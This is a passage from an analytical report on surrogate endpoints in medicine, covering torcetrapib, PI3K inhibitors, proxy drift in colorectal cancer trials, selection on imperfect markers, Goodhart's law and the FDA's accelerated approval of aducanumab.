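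After a year, HDL had risen by 72% in the torcetrapib group and LDL had fallen by 25%. LDL cholesterol is one of the FDA's most trusted surrogates, so the drug looked good on both measurements. But patients taking it had a 25% higher rate of major cardiovascular events than the other patients (hazard ratio 1.25, 95% confidence interval 1.09 to 1.44) and a 58% higher death rate (1.58, 1.14 to 2.19). The investigators ended the trial on December 2, 2006. *Improving Assessment of Drug Safety Through Proteomics* reports absolute increases of 1.2 percentage points for cardiovascular events and 0.4 for deaths. Harm that small would be very hard to detect without a trial of this size.

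The standard explanation is that torcetrapib had side effects unrelated to CETP. *Beyond Body Weight*, a review of how researchers choose drug doses, cites higher blood pressure, disturbed blood salts and a rise in aldosterone, a hormone that makes the body retain salt. Blood pressure rose by about 5 mm Hg in the trial. The drug also raised it in rats, which don't have CETP, so at least that effect can't come from blocking the protein.

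However, blood pressure doesn't explain the deaths. The American College of Cardiology's *ILLUMINATE Presented at AHA 2007* (2010) notes that patients whose systolic pressure rose more had a lower death rate than those whose pressure rose less. Aldosterone is a better candidate, because excess aldosterone lowers potassium, and patients on torcetrapib whose potassium fell more than average had a higher risk of death. But the investigators found this link by searching the data afterwards, and they couldn't rule out that blocking CETP was itself harmful.

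*High-Density Lipoprotein* rejects the side-effect explanation altogether, because side effects would have to account for the extra deaths and cancel the large benefit expected from the cholesterol changes, which it considers highly unlikely. This assumes that raising HDL saves lives, so the argument is more convincing against the HDL theory than against the side-effect explanation. A related drug, dalcetrapib, didn't raise blood pressure and still didn't reduce cardiovascular deaths.

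The simplest reading of both trials is that raising HDL does little for patients and that torcetrapib itself was harmful. The drug also lowered LDL, which should have prevented some deaths, so its direct harm was probably somewhat larger than the net harm seen in the trial.

### PI3K inhibitors in blood cancers

PI3K inhibitors block enzymes that help cancerous white blood cells grow and survive. Healthy immune cells use the same enzymes, so the drugs can also cause severe infections and inflammation of the bowel, liver or lungs. The FDA's *Phosphatidylinositol 3-Kinase (PI3K) Inhibitors in Hematologic Malignancies* (2022) reports serious adverse reactions in as many as 65% of patients in some trials.

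The DUO trial compared one of these drugs, duvelisib, with an antibody, ofatumumab, in 319 people whose chronic lymphocytic leukaemia or a closely related lymphoma had returned or resisted treatment. The results are in *Duvelisib NDA 211155*, a presentation to the FDA's advisers by one of the agency's doctors (Richardson, 2022). In 2018 the agency gave duvelisib regular approval for patients who had already had at least two treatments. Among such patients in the trial, median progression-free survival was 16.4 months with duvelisib and 9.1 with ofatumumab (hazard ratio 0.40, 95% confidence interval 0.27 to 0.59). The hazard ratio in the early survival data, 0.82, also favoured duvelisib, but its confidence interval ran from 0.49 to 1.37.

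The FDA had required five years of survival data because it was concerned about fatal side effects. After five years, 80 of all 160 patients assigned to duvelisib had died, compared with 70 of 159 assigned to ofatumumab. The causes of death closely fit the first route. Fewer patients in the duvelisib group had died of their cancer (21 versus 26), but many more had died of adverse events (23 versus 5), mainly infections.

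A lethal drug can improve progression-free survival, even though the measure counts deaths as well as tumour growth. In the first years, far more patients had their cancer progress than died of side effects, and a long delay in progression outweighed those deaths in the total.

The evidence of harm is still uncertain. The five-year hazard ratio for death was 1.09, with an interval from 0.79 to 1.51, which is compatible with a modest benefit or a serious harm. Patients also took duvelisib for longer than ofatumumab, which gave side effects more time to appear. On the other hand, 90 of the ofatumumab patients switched to duvelisib when their disease progressed, and nine of them then died of adverse events, which may have hidden part of the difference between the groups. The trial does establish that a 60% reduction in the rate of progression or death didn't bring a detectable gain in survival.

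Richardson set DUO beside five other randomised trials of the class:

| Treatment tested | Deaths with PI3K inhibitor | Deaths in control group | Hazard ratio for death (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duvelisib against ofatumumab | 80 of 160 | 70 of 159 | 1.09 (0.79–1.51) |
| Idelalisib added to bendamustine and rituximab, untreated leukaemia | 12 of 157 | 4 of 154 | 3.34 (1.08–10.39) |
| Idelalisib added to rituximab, slow-growing lymphoma | 10 of 191 | 1 of 95 | 4.74 (0.60–37.12) |
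| Idelalisib added to bendamustine and rituximab, slow-growing lymphoma | 27 of 320 | 9 of 155 | 1.51 (0.71–3.23) |
| Copanlisib added to rituximab, slow-growing lymphoma | 56 of 307 | 32 of 151 | 0.87 (0.57–1.35) |
| Umbralisib and ublituximab against standard treatment, leukaemia | Not public | Not public | 1.23 (not public) |

Only one of the intervals excludes 1, and that trial had just 16 deaths. Five of the six hazard ratios are above 1, but if the drugs had no effect on survival, at least five would be above 1 by chance about 11% of the time. The case for harm therefore depends on combining the survival figures with the deaths from infection and the known effect of these drugs on the immune system.

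In April 2022 the FDA's advisers voted 16 to 0, with one abstention, that future approvals of PI3K inhibitors in blood cancers should be based on randomised trials, as OncLive's *ODAC Unanimously Votes to Recommend Randomized Data for Approval of PI3K Inhibitors* reported. A trial without a comparison group can measure how many tumours shrink, but not whether more patients die than would have died on another treatment. That September the advisers voted against duvelisib in leukaemia. By then companies had withdrawn duvelisib, idelalisib and umbralisib as treatments for follicular lymphoma.

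### Proxy drift in colorectal cancer

A surrogate can also become less reliable through proxy drift, in which the link between a measurement and what it stands for weakens over time, even though the measurement itself stays the same. This seems to have happened to progression-free survival in advanced colorectal cancer. Buyse, Burzykowski and colleagues (2007), in *Progression-free survival is a surrogate for survival in advanced colorectal cancer*, analysed ten older chemotherapy trials with 3,089 patients and found a trial-level R² of 0.98. Shi, de Gramont and colleagues (2015), in *Individual Patient Data Analysis of Progression-Free Survival Versus Overall Survival*, repeated the analysis on 22 trials that ran between 1997 and 2006, with 16,762 patients. They found an R² of 0.46 (confidence interval 0.24 to 0.68), or 0.54 by a second method.

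That drop exaggerates the change. Without the one outlying trial, the older R² was only about 0.55, well inside the newer interval.

Other parts of the two analyses are better evidence of drift. The correlation between individual patients' progression-free and overall survival fell from 0.82 to 0.51, and a single trial of 148 patients can't have had much influence on that. The surrogate threshold effect also became much stricter, falling from 0.77 even without the outlier to 0.57 in the newer trials, so a drug had to cut the rate of progression or death by 43% before one could predict a survival benefit. Of Shi and colleagues' 43 treatment comparisons, 20 showed a significant difference in progression-free survival but only eight showed one in overall survival.

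The main reason is probably better treatment after the cancer progresses. Suppose patients once lived six months before progression and six months after it, and a new drug extends the first period by three months. Total survival rises from 12 months to 15, a gain of 25%. If later drugs now keep patients alive for 18 months after progression, the same three months raise survival from 24 months to 27, a gain of 12.5%. The drug works as well as before, but its effect on survival is harder to distinguish from the variation in how long patients live after progression.

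In the newer trials, median survival after progression was nearly ten months, longer than the 8.3 months before it. In most of these trials, more than half of patients received further treatment. *Overall Survival in Phase 3 Clinical Trials*, a review of colorectal cancer trials from 1986 to 2016, similarly found that among patients receiving the new drug as their first treatment for advanced disease, overall survival rose by 5.7 months per decade, but progression-free survival rose by only 1.4 months.

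Patients in the control group may receive the new drug once their cancer progresses. Shi and colleagues describe how this affected two chemotherapy drugs in the late 1990s. The irinotecan trial didn't allow this switching, found longer progression-free and overall survival, and led to FDA approval. The oxaliplatin trial allowed switching and found a benefit only in progression-free survival, and the FDA rejected the drug at the time. A later trial compared the two drugs directly, each with the same partner drugs, and patients on oxaliplatin did better on both measures. In this case, progression-free survival was a better guide than overall survival, which had misled the FDA.

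New kinds of drugs are the other likely reason, though the evidence for this is weaker. About 44% of patients in the newer trials received biologic drugs, which target particular molecules that tumours depend on, and a line fitted to chemotherapy trials might not hold for them. But when Shi and colleagues looked only at comparisons without biologics, the R² didn't recover. It was 0.35 by one method and 0.59 by the other, against 0.45 and 0.52 for comparisons with biologics. The older surrogate had also worked in a first test with new drugs. In three trials of irinotecan or oxaliplatin, the 95% intervals for the survival effects predicted by Buyse and colleagues' 2007 model included the observed results.

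Surrogates don't always become less reliable over time. In advanced soft tissue sarcoma, *Surrogacy of intermediate endpoints for overall survival in randomized controlled trials* found a slightly higher R² in trials published after 2012 (0.59) than in earlier ones (0.46). The analysis used only published averages from 21 trials, so the difference may be due to chance, but it shows no sign of a decline.

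Researchers have also tried to improve the surrogate by extending it to cover the next treatment. "Progression-free survival 2" (PFS2) runs until the cancer progresses a second time, on that next treatment, or the patient dies. *Progression-free survival 2 (PFS2) as a surrogate endpoint for overall survival (OS)* (2026) tested this in breast cancer and found an R² of 0.51 across 15 trials and 0.31 in the nine with longer follow-up. PFS2 takes longer to measure than progression-free survival, so there is little reason to use it if it predicts survival no better than this.

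### What selecting on a proxy does

A company tests many candidate drugs and keeps the ones that score best on the surrogate. This selection makes an imperfect surrogate more misleading than you would expect from its correlation with the clinical outcome.

Suppose each candidate has a marker score and a true benefit, both standardised to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that the two are jointly normal (each follows a bell curve and they are related by a straight line) with correlation ρ. The expected benefit of a candidate with score m is

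E(benefit | marker = m) = ρm

With a correlation of 0.5, a drug that scores 4 on the marker should have a benefit of about 2. On average, the other half of its score comes from luck or a property unrelated to helping patients.

For a company that keeps the top fraction p of candidates, the average marker score among those it keeps is φ(c)/p, where c is the cut-off score and φ(c) is the height of the bell curve there. Multiplying by ρ gives their average benefit, in standard deviations:

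| Share of candidates kept | Average marker score | Average benefit, ρ = 0.9 | Average benefit, ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 2.67 | 2.40 | 1.33 |
| Top 0.1% | 3.37 | 3.03 | 1.68 |
| Top 0.01% | 3.96 | 3.56 | 1.98 |

A company that uses the better marker to pick the best 1% of candidates gets a benefit of about 2.4. One that uses the worse marker to pick the best 0.01% gets about 2.0, even though it screens 100 times as many candidates for each one it keeps. It would have to pick roughly the best one in 470,000 to match the first company.

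The results of the company with the worse marker would also look better. The drugs it keeps have an average marker score of 3.96, compared with 2.67 for the other company, so anyone comparing the companies by score would choose the wrong one.

### Faster screening and fewer drugs

*When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) uses this kind of model to explain a long decline in the productivity of drug research. Between 1950 and 2010, the inflation-adjusted cost of developing a new drug rose nearly 100-fold, though research tools improved over much of that time. In the 1980s and 1990s, the number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make in a year grew perhaps 800-fold, and DNA sequencing has become more than a billion times faster since the 1970s. Yet drugs entering clinical trials were more likely to fail than in the 1970s.

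In Scannell and Bosley's model, a company scores candidates with a cheap test, such as how tightly a molecule binds to a protein, and advances those above a threshold. They calculated what share of the advanced candidates would also exceed a second threshold on the final outcome, usually approval by a regulator. Over much of the range they examined, raising the correlation between test and outcome by 0.1 increased this share more than screening ten times as many candidates did. When the correlation was very low, screening even thousands of times more candidates barely helped.

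The trade-off between more screening and a higher correlation depends on what a company wants. If it cares about average benefit, the table above shows that the two are closer in value. Starting from the top 1% at a correlation of 0.5, a tenfold increase in screening adds 0.35 to the average benefit, while raising the correlation to 0.6 adds 0.27. The correlation matters more once screening is already intense, as it is in modern drug discovery.

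Using several weak tests in a row doesn't solve the problem. In one of their examples, a single test with a correlation of 0.9 needed 14 candidates for each true success, while two tests with correlations of 0.7 needed 33 and three with correlations of 0.6 needed 70. The single test also let through a smaller share of failures. A second test can even make decisions worse if it correlates strongly with the first but only weakly with the outcome, because it mostly repeats the first test's mistakes.

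Scannell and Bosley suggest that the average quality of the tests has fallen because the good ones fall out of use. Once researchers have an animal or laboratory model that reliably predicts which drugs will treat a disease, they find good drugs and have little reason to keep using the model. Research moves to diseases with poor models, which stay in use because the diseases remain uncured. Scannell and Bosley also blame a fashion for simple molecular tests, which are fast and easy for managers to count. Unlike the drift in colorectal cancer, this process can lower the average quality of the tests in use without any individual test getting worse.

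The main weakness of this account is that nobody has measured the decline. In the model, a small fall in correlation could offset a huge gain in speed, but this doesn't establish that the fall occurred. Scannell and Bosley present it as a hypothesis and concede that researchers can't measure these correlations precisely, since that would mean giving large numbers of untested compounds to people. *Rewiring Drug Research and Development through Human Data-Driven Discovery (HD3)* cites estimates that other laboratories can't reproduce 75–90% of preclinical findings from leading journals. This is evidence that many laboratory results are unreliable today, but only weak evidence that they were more reliable in 1960.

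There are also rival explanations. Kannt and Wieland (2016), in *Managing risks in drug discovery*, point to poor risk management and to existing treatments that are increasingly hard to improve on. Others think researchers found the easy drugs first. Scannell and Bosley reply that people who argue this rarely define "easy" except by how cheaply researchers found the drug, which makes the argument circular. They add that these people underestimate how hard the early discoveries were.

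Despite that reply, competition from better existing drugs could explain part of the decline, even if the quality of the tests hasn't fallen. In Scannell and Bosley's own model, a higher standard for success makes successes rarer, and the same tests then perform worse even though their correlations haven't changed.

The decline also seems to have paused. Drug approvals rose from about 2012, which Scannell and Bosley attribute to better tests for rare diseases and for cancer subtypes with simple genetic causes. This is plausible, but many cancer drugs in this period were approved on surrogates, which makes approval an awkward measure of success. Some of the rise could reflect drugs that shrink tumours without extending survival, which the model would count as true successes.

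### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for control purposes. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen.

The simplest form is "regressional". If a marker equals the true benefit plus random error, then choosing the highest scores also means choosing large errors. This is the effect in the table of selected candidates, and Manheim and Garrabrant regard it as unavoidable with any inexact measurement. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* questions whether it belongs under Goodhart's law at all, because selection only makes it obvious that the correlation was imperfect from the start, and doesn't make it collapse. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of rational agents, calls it the easiest form to beat,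 because anyone who knows the correlation can correct for it. Multiplying the marker scores in the table by ρ gives an unbiased estimate of the benefit, but it can't recover the better drugs that the marker missed.

When the marker score and the benefit are jointly normal, selecting harder on the marker always increases the expected benefit, but more slowly than the marker score. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved that selecting harder can become useless or harmful if very large errors are common enough.

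For example, suppose a laboratory test has a correlation of 0.9 with benefit, except that one compound in 1,000 interferes with the equipment and scores 10 whatever its real effect. If a company keeps the top 1% of compounds, a tenth of those will be interfering compounds, and the average benefit will be about 2.2, still close to the 2.4 in the table. If it keeps only the top 0.1%, all of them will be interfering compounds, and the average benefit will be zero.

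"Extremal" failure happens when selection pushes the marker beyond the range anyone has studied. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for, so the relationship between its readings and storm damage changes when the damage is greatest. Extremal failure may also have played a part in ILLUMINATE, where torcetrapib raised HDL by 72%, because the studies that linked HDL to heart disease had mostly compared people with ordinary levels.

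In the "causal" form, acting on the marker breaks its link with the goal. If a teacher raises a student's grades without teaching anything, the grades stop measuring what the student knows. The same problem arises in medicine when a marker and an outcome share a cause. Extra heartbeats helped predict death as long as they reflected the state of the heart. Once a drug had suppressed them, a patient with few extra beats could be in more danger than before treatment.

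The colorectal cancer results don't fit this definition well. Manheim and Garrabrant reserve the term for cases in which optimisation itself breaks the link between the surrogate and the outcome. Progression-free survival became a weaker predictor of overall survival largely because patients had better treatments available after their cancer progressed, so it would probably have weakened even if no company had used it to select drugs.

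In the "adversarial" form, a second party knows which measurement the decision-maker will use. The social scientist Donald Campbell stated it as a law: the more people rely on a number for social decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures". Manheim and Garrabrant also cite the story, possibly a legend, that British officials in India paid a reward for dead cobras, so people began breeding cobras. Developers who train AI models towards a benchmark have a similar incentive, since customers and investors see the score.

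A drug company that knows the FDA will accept tumour shrinkage or progression-free survival can, without falsifying anything, choose the compounds, patients and doses that do best on that measurement. This may have happened with the PI3K inhibitors. The FDA criticised their developers for concentrating on doses at or near the highest patients could tolerate. With duvelisib, higher exposure brought more infections but no measurable gain in effectiveness, and the company had barely tested whether a lower dose would have worked as well.

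## Aducanumab: approval on the removal of amyloid

Five years of survival data eventually showed that the PI3K inhibitor duvelisib did not help patients live longer, despite its better surrogate result. No comparable data exist for aducanumab, the Alzheimer's drug that the FDA approved in 2021 because it removed amyloid from the brain. Biogen, which sold the drug as Aduhelm, took it off the market in 2024 without finishing the confirmatory trial, so nobody knows whether it helped patients.

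### The amyloid hypothesis

People with Alzheimer's disease have clumps of a protein called amyloid between their brain cells. These clumps, or plaques, can build up for decades before the first symptoms. According to the amyloid hypothesis, this build-up starts the disease by damaging brain cells directly and by causing a second protein, tau, to form tangles that kill more of them. If so, a drug that removes amyloid early enough should slow memory loss.

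Companies had tried to treat Alzheimer's by targeting amyloid for about 25 years, and their large trials of antibodies against it had failed. In *Two Randomized Phase 3 Studies of Aducanumab in Early Alzheimer's Disease*, Budd Haeberlein, Aisen and colleagues (2022) point out that those trials were a poor test of whether removing amyloid slows the disease, because the earlier antibodies hadn't reduced plaque and some of the patients had no amyloid. Aducanumab clearly removed plaque in a small early trial called PRIME, where patients' decline also seemed to slow.

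### Two identical trials with different results

Biogen started a trial called ENGAGE in August 2015 and an identical one, EMERGE, a month later. Together they treated 3,285 people aged 50 to 85 who had mild cognitive impairment or mild dementia and whose brain scans showed amyloid. The investigators randomly assigned each person to a low dose of aducanumab, a high dose or a placebo, given by infusion every four weeks for 76 weeks.

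The main outcome was the change after 78 weeks on the Clinical Dementia Rating–Sum of Boxes (CDR-SB), an 18-point scale on which a higher score is worse. Raters score thinking and everyday functioning based on what the patient and a relative or carer tell them. Biogen expected patients on placebo to worsen by 2 points and made the trials large enough to detect a benefit of 0.5 points.

Partway through the trials, Biogen raised the high dose for carriers of ApoE4, a gene variant that makes brain swelling more likely on the drug. About two-thirds of the patients were carriers. Biogen at first limited those in the high-dose group to 6 mg per kilogram of body weight, then raised the limit to 10 mg in March 2017. EMERGE lagged behind ENGAGE in recruiting, so more of its patients joined in time to benefit from the change.

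Biogen stopped both trials on March 21, 2019, after an independent committee reviewed the interim results. The plan was to stop if every dose in both trials had less than a 20% chance of ending with a significant benefit. To estimate those chances, the statisticians pooled the trials and assumed the drug worked about equally well in each. But patients on the high dose were declining 18% more slowly than those on placebo in EMERGE and 15% faster in ENGAGE. Budd Haeberlein and colleagues later recalculated the chances for each trial separately and got 59% for the high dose in EMERGE and 0% in ENGAGE, so the trials would have continued by that method.

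More results had come in by the day of the announcement, and Biogen analysed the larger set. The table combines the clinical results with the change on brain scans, from Biogen's *Evaluating the Evidence of Aducanumab Treatment Benefit*. Amyloid is in centiloids, a scale on which 0 is typical of a healthy young adult and 100 is typical of a person with Alzheimer's. Both columns show the difference from placebo.

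| Group | Amyloid removed (centiloids) | Effect on decline (CDR-SB points) |
|---|---|---|
| ENGAGE, low dose | 38.5 | 0.18 less decline |
| EMERGE, low dose | 41.3 | 0.26 less decline |
| ENGAGE, high dose | 53.5 | 0.03 more decline |
| EMERGE, high dose | 64.2 | 0.39 less decline |

Only the high dose in EMERGE had a statistically significant clinical effect. Patients taking it declined 22% less than those on placebo, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 0.09 to 0.69 points. In ENGAGE, the interval for the high dose ran from a benefit of 0.26 points to a harm of 0.33. Averaging the two high-dose results, weighted by their precision, gives a benefit of about 0.18 points with an interval from −0.03 to 0.39, so the trials together neither establish a benefit nor rule one out.

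In October 2019 Biogen announced that it would apply for approval after all. According to Practical Neurology's *Detailed Results of Phase 3 Trials of Aducanumab for Alzheimer's Disease Presented* (2019), it planned to rely on EMERGE and on a subset of ENGAGE patients it had chosen after seeing the results. Biogen explained this by saying that too few people in ENGAGE had received enough of the 10 mg dose.

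FDA staff were by then working closely with the company on the analysis. *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022), a report by the US House Committees on Oversight and Reform and on Energy and Commerce, records at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges between the FDA and the company in a year.

### The advisers' vote and the statistician's dissent

On November 6, 2020, the FDA took the application to 11 outside advisers. Its own reviewers disagreed with each other. Kevin Krudys, who reviewed the clinical evidence, found EMERGE persuasive and thought ENGAGE did not detract from it. Tristan Massie, the statistical reviewer, saw no compelling evidence that the drug worked and called for another trial. Of the two, only Krudys presented his review at the meeting, though the advisers had read Massie's beforehand.

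Alzforum's *Aducanumab Still Needs to Prove Itself, Researchers Say* reports Massie's argument that if the higher dose explained the success of EMERGE, patients on the drug should have declined more slowly after Biogen raised the dose limit. Massie found that their rate of decline hardly changed. In the placebo group, patients who joined after the change declined by an average of 1.75 points, compared with 1.51 for those who joined before it. Biogen replied that the placebo group's greater decline had made little difference to the result.

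Massie also noted that the benefit in EMERGE appeared only in ApoE4 carriers. Noncarriers had been allowed 10 mg from the start and received more doses at that level, yet they did no better than patients on placebo. This is hard to reconcile with Biogen's explanation for ENGAGE.

Side effects may also have revealed who was taking the drug. About a third of the high-dose group had brain swelling, which usually caused no symptoms but could lead doctors to pause treatment and order extra scans. The raters didn't know about the swelling, but they relied on patients and relatives who could guess that the patient was on the drug. Biogen said the result held up when it excluded scores recorded after the swelling. Massie answered that excluding those scores made the groups no longer comparable.

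Scott Emerson, a biostatistician on the panel, said that an ineffective drug would produce one positive trial and one failed trial 40% of the time, according to Alzforum. That figure looks much too high. If a drug does nothing, the chance that at least one of two trials shows a significant benefit is about 5%. The chance that both do is only about 1 in 1,600, which is why the FDA usually wants two positive trials. Biogen had only one, which is much weaker evidence.

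The panel voted on four questions, which Oakes (2020), in *Adcomm gives big thumbs down to aducanumab*, reported:

| Question | Yes | No | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is EMERGE, viewed alone, strong evidence that the drug works? | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Does PRIME support that conclusion? | 0 | 7 | 4 |
| Is there strong evidence of an effect on the biology of the disease? | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| Given everything, can EMERGE be the primary evidence that the drug works? | 0 | 10 | 1 |

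The FDA did not ask the panel whether removing amyloid was reasonably likely to help patients. Billy Dunn, who directed the FDA's Office of Neuroscience, told the panel that the agency was "not using the amyloid as a surrogate for efficacy".

### From slowing decline to removing plaque

Seven months later the FDA approved the drug on exactly that surrogate. The claim changed in these steps:

1. In July 2020 Biogen applied for regular approval on the claim that aducanumab slows decline. The advisers rejected the evidence for this in November.

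2. On April 7, 2021, an internal council of FDA experts also gave unfavourable feedback on regular approval. According to the House committees, nobody had presented accelerated approval to the council as an option.

3. On April 26 senior officials met to consider accelerated approval based on the removal of amyloid. Most supported it. Sylva Collins, who directed the FDA's Office of Biostatistics, dissented because she thought there was too little evidence for any type of approval, as Axios' *Top FDA officials thought scant evidence was enough to approve Alzheimer's drug* (2021) reported. Two days later the FDA told Biogen it was considering this route.

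4. In May the FDA edited Biogen's draft label. The company had written that the drug was "indicated to delay clinical decline in patients with Alzheimer's disease". The FDA changed this to "indicated for the treatment of Alzheimer's disease".

5. On June 7 the FDA granted accelerated approval. The claim was now that aducanumab removes plaque, and that removing plaque is reasonably likely to slow decline.

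The new claim was that aducanumab removed amyloid and that this was reasonably likely to predict a clinical benefit. The first half was much easier to defend, because the drug had removed amyloid in every trial that measured it and Massie's objections concerned the clinical benefit. But the case for giving it to patients now depended on the second half, which contradicted the FDA's own advice to companies. In its 2018 guidance on early Alzheimer's disease, which was still in force on the day of the approval, the agency said there was no sufficiently reliable evidence that an effect on markers such as amyloid would be reasonably likely to predict a benefit.

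In *Accelerated Approval of Aducanumab NDA for Alzheimer's Disease*, Dunn (2021) explained the decision to the panel's chair. FDA staff had discussed accelerated approval earlier in the drug's development but left it out of the panel meeting, which was about clinical benefit. After the vote, they reconsidered it because of the uncertainty that ENGAGE had created. The law did not require the FDA to return to the panel, but doing so would have been wise, since the advisers were well qualified to answer the new scientific question.

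Three members of the FDA's advisory panel resigned in protest. One, Aaron Kesselheim of Harvard Medical School, called the approval "probably the worst drug approval decision in recent U.S. history". Several panel members also co-wrote *Revisiting FDA Approval of Aducanumab* (Alexander, Knopman and colleagues), which argued that doubts about amyloid as a surrogate made the decision unwise. Other specialists welcomed the approval. Jeffrey Cummings of the University of Nevada told Alzforum that the FDA had been courageous and that the results for aducanumab were consistent with those emerging for similar antibodies.

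### Biogen's claims, the price and the withdrawal

Biogen never adopted the FDA's more cautious position on the clinical evidence. After the panel's vote, Samantha Budd Haeberlein, who led the drug's clinical development, told Alzforum that EMERGE had demonstrated "substantial evidence of clinical effectiveness". In its press release on the day of the approval, the company called Aduhelm the first treatment "to address a defining pathology of the disease". This was accurate, but a patient could easily take it to mean that the drug was known to slow the disease.

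Aducanumab's first label covered everyone with Alzheimer's disease, although the trials had included only people at an early stage. The FDA had suggested the broad wording. Biogen decided not to object, although its staff had worried that accepting the wording would cost the company credibility. In July 2021, after criticism from doctors, the FDA narrowed the label at Biogen's request.

Biogen priced aducanumab at $56,000 a year. The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review, which assesses whether drugs are worth their cost, had estimated a fair price at between $2,500 and $8,000. Internal documents show that Biogen hoped for sales of up to $18 billion a year and estimated that the drug could cost Medicare, the government insurance programme for older Americans, $12 billion in one year. Several large hospitals and insurers declined to offer or cover the drug. Sales for 2021 came to $3 million,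 and Biogen then halved the price.

In April 2022 Medicare decided to cover aducanumab only for patients in approved studies. This ended the drug's commercial prospects, and the following month Biogen said it was dismantling most of the drug's sales operation. The FDA and Medicare had looked at the same evidence, but Medicare would not pay for routine use until someone had shown that the drug helped patients.

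The House committees published their findings that December, after 18 months of work. They concluded that the FDA's collaboration with Biogen was atypical and poorly documented, and that the joint briefing document for the advisers had not fairly represented the statisticians' views. Biogen pointed to an internal FDA review that had found the company's early contacts with the agency appropriate, according to HealthDay's *Congressional Report Slams FDA, Drugmaker Over Approval of Alzheimer's Drug Aduhelm*. Good Morning America reported that the FDA told ABC News it had based the approval on its scientific evaluation and had begun to make the changes the committees recommended.

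The FDA had given Biogen until August 2029 to complete the confirmatory trial. In January 2024 the company announced that it would end the trial and stop selling the drug that year. It said it wanted to spend the money on other Alzheimer's treatments and that the decision had nothing to do with safety or effectiveness.

Aducanumab's benefit has therefore been neither confirmed nor disproved. According to slides from a University of Washington course (2022), the FDA should not have approved the drug if it doesn't work, and if it does, the way Biogen designed, ran and analysed the trials failed to provide the evidence and delayed a proper approval.

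### The FDA's defence

In *Approval of Aducanumab for Alzheimer Disease*, Dunn, Stein and Cavazzoni (2021) defended the FDA's decision. They agreed with the advisers that the clinical results were not convincing enough on their own, but argued that the law requires only a surrogate that is "reasonably likely" to predict benefit. Patients had told the agency they would accept some uncertainty in exchange for earlier access. If the drug did work, those who waited years for another trial would not regain the brain function they had lost.

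They gave two reasons to trust the surrogate. First, larger reductions in plaque generally went with slower decline in aducanumab's trials, and the FDA's pharmacologists found a similar relationship across other antibodies. Second, the antibodies that had failed had removed little or no plaque, so one would expect them to fail if removing plaque mattered.

The FDA told the House committees that it had also relied on results for two other antibodies, lecanemab and donanemab, and that some of these results were not available when the advisers met. A mid-stage trial of donanemab, published in March 2021, had found that the drug removed amyloid and slowed decline. Gil Rabinovici, a neurologist at the University of California, San Francisco, was surprised that the FDA had accepted amyloid as a surrogate, but he told Alzforum that this was the only trial he knew of that had definitively linked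 the two effects. The FDA's change of mind was therefore less arbitrary than the three weeks between the council's meeting and the call to Biogen make it seem.

Part of the argument is circular, however. The FDA had decided that EMERGE and PRIME did not convincingly show a clinical benefit, but then used the apparent benefit in those trials as evidence that removing plaque helps patients. If the result in EMERGE was partly due to chance, the relationship the FDA saw there between plaque and decline was too.

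ENGAGE also weakens the case for amyloid removal as a surrogate. The high dose in that trial removed about 83% as much amyloid as it did in EMERGE. If the benefit were proportional to the amyloid removed, patients on that dose should have declined by about 0.33 points less than those on placebo, but the upper limit of the confidence interval was a benefit of 0.26. The two trials are compatible only if the drug's true effect was smaller than the EMERGE estimate.

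Across the four groups in the first table, the trial-level R² is only about 0.07. Without the high-dose group in ENGAGE, it rises to about 0.92. Four points are far too few to validate a surrogate, and the two groups in each trial share a placebo group. But the calculation shows how much the FDA's case depended on treating the high-dose ENGAGE result as a chance failure. The agency's pharmacologists thought it probably was one. They may have been right, but a new trial was the only good way to find out.

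The choice of marker also mattered. Tau in the blood, another sign of the disease, improved slightly more in ENGAGE, where patients didn't benefit, than in EMERGE. In both trials, the fluid-filled spaces in the brain, which usually expand as the brain shrinks, grew more in patients on aducanumab than in those on placebo. Nobody has established that this growth harmed patients, but a regulator using it as the surrogate would have rejected the drug.

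### Losing plaque and getting better

The FDA also cited links between plaque and decline among individual patients. Budd Haeberlein and colleagues found modest correlations among the treated patients in EMERGE but no apparent correlation in ENGAGE. Massie thought neither trial showed a compelling correlation.

Even a strong correlation between plaque loss and slower decline would have been weak support for the approval, because it is an individual-level association. The treated patients who lost the most plaque were often those who had received the most drug. Patients who had brain swelling often had to pause treatment, and those who dropped out also received less of the drug. If the patients who could tolerate every infusion were already healthier, they would have lost more plaque and declined more slowly even if plaque had no effect on decline. The same problem affects the FDA's finding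 that patients with higher exposure to the drug did better, because the investigators had randomised the assigned dose but not the amount each patient received.

The amyloid hypothesis doesn't settle the question either. Amyloid could start the disease and still be a poor target once symptoms appear, if the damage to brain cells then continues without it. The FDA lacked trial-level evidence from several drugs that remove different amounts of plaque.

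### What later antibodies show

More of that evidence came from large trials of three other antibodies. In November 2022, Roche reported that two trials of gantenerumab had failed. Eisai and Biogen's lecanemab succeeded in the Clarity AD trial, and Eli Lilly's donanemab succeeded in TRAILBLAZER-ALZ 2. The table compares their results with those of high-dose aducanumab. A positive effect means less decline than on placebo.

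| Drug and trial | Amyloid removed (centiloids) | Effect on CDR-SB, points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Aducanumab, ENGAGE | 54 | −0.03 (−0.33 to 0.26) |
| Gantenerumab, GRADUATE II | 56 | 0.19 (−0.17 to 0.55) |
| Lecanemab, Clarity AD | 59 | 0.45 (0.23 to 0.67) |
| Aducanumab, EMERGE | 64 | 0.39 (0.09 to 0.69) |
| Gantenerumab, GRADUATE I | 66 | 0.31 (−0.05 to 0.66) |
| Donanemab, TRAILBLAZER-ALZ 2 | 86 | 0.70 (0.45 to 0.95) |

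These results support the surrogate more than many of the FDA's critics expected. Five of the six estimates favour the drug, and the antibody that removed the most plaque also had the largest effect. A line through the six points has an R² of about 0.7, or about 0.5 without donanemab. The fit is only a rough guide, because the gantenerumab trials lasted 27 months and the others about 18, and the patients differed between trials.

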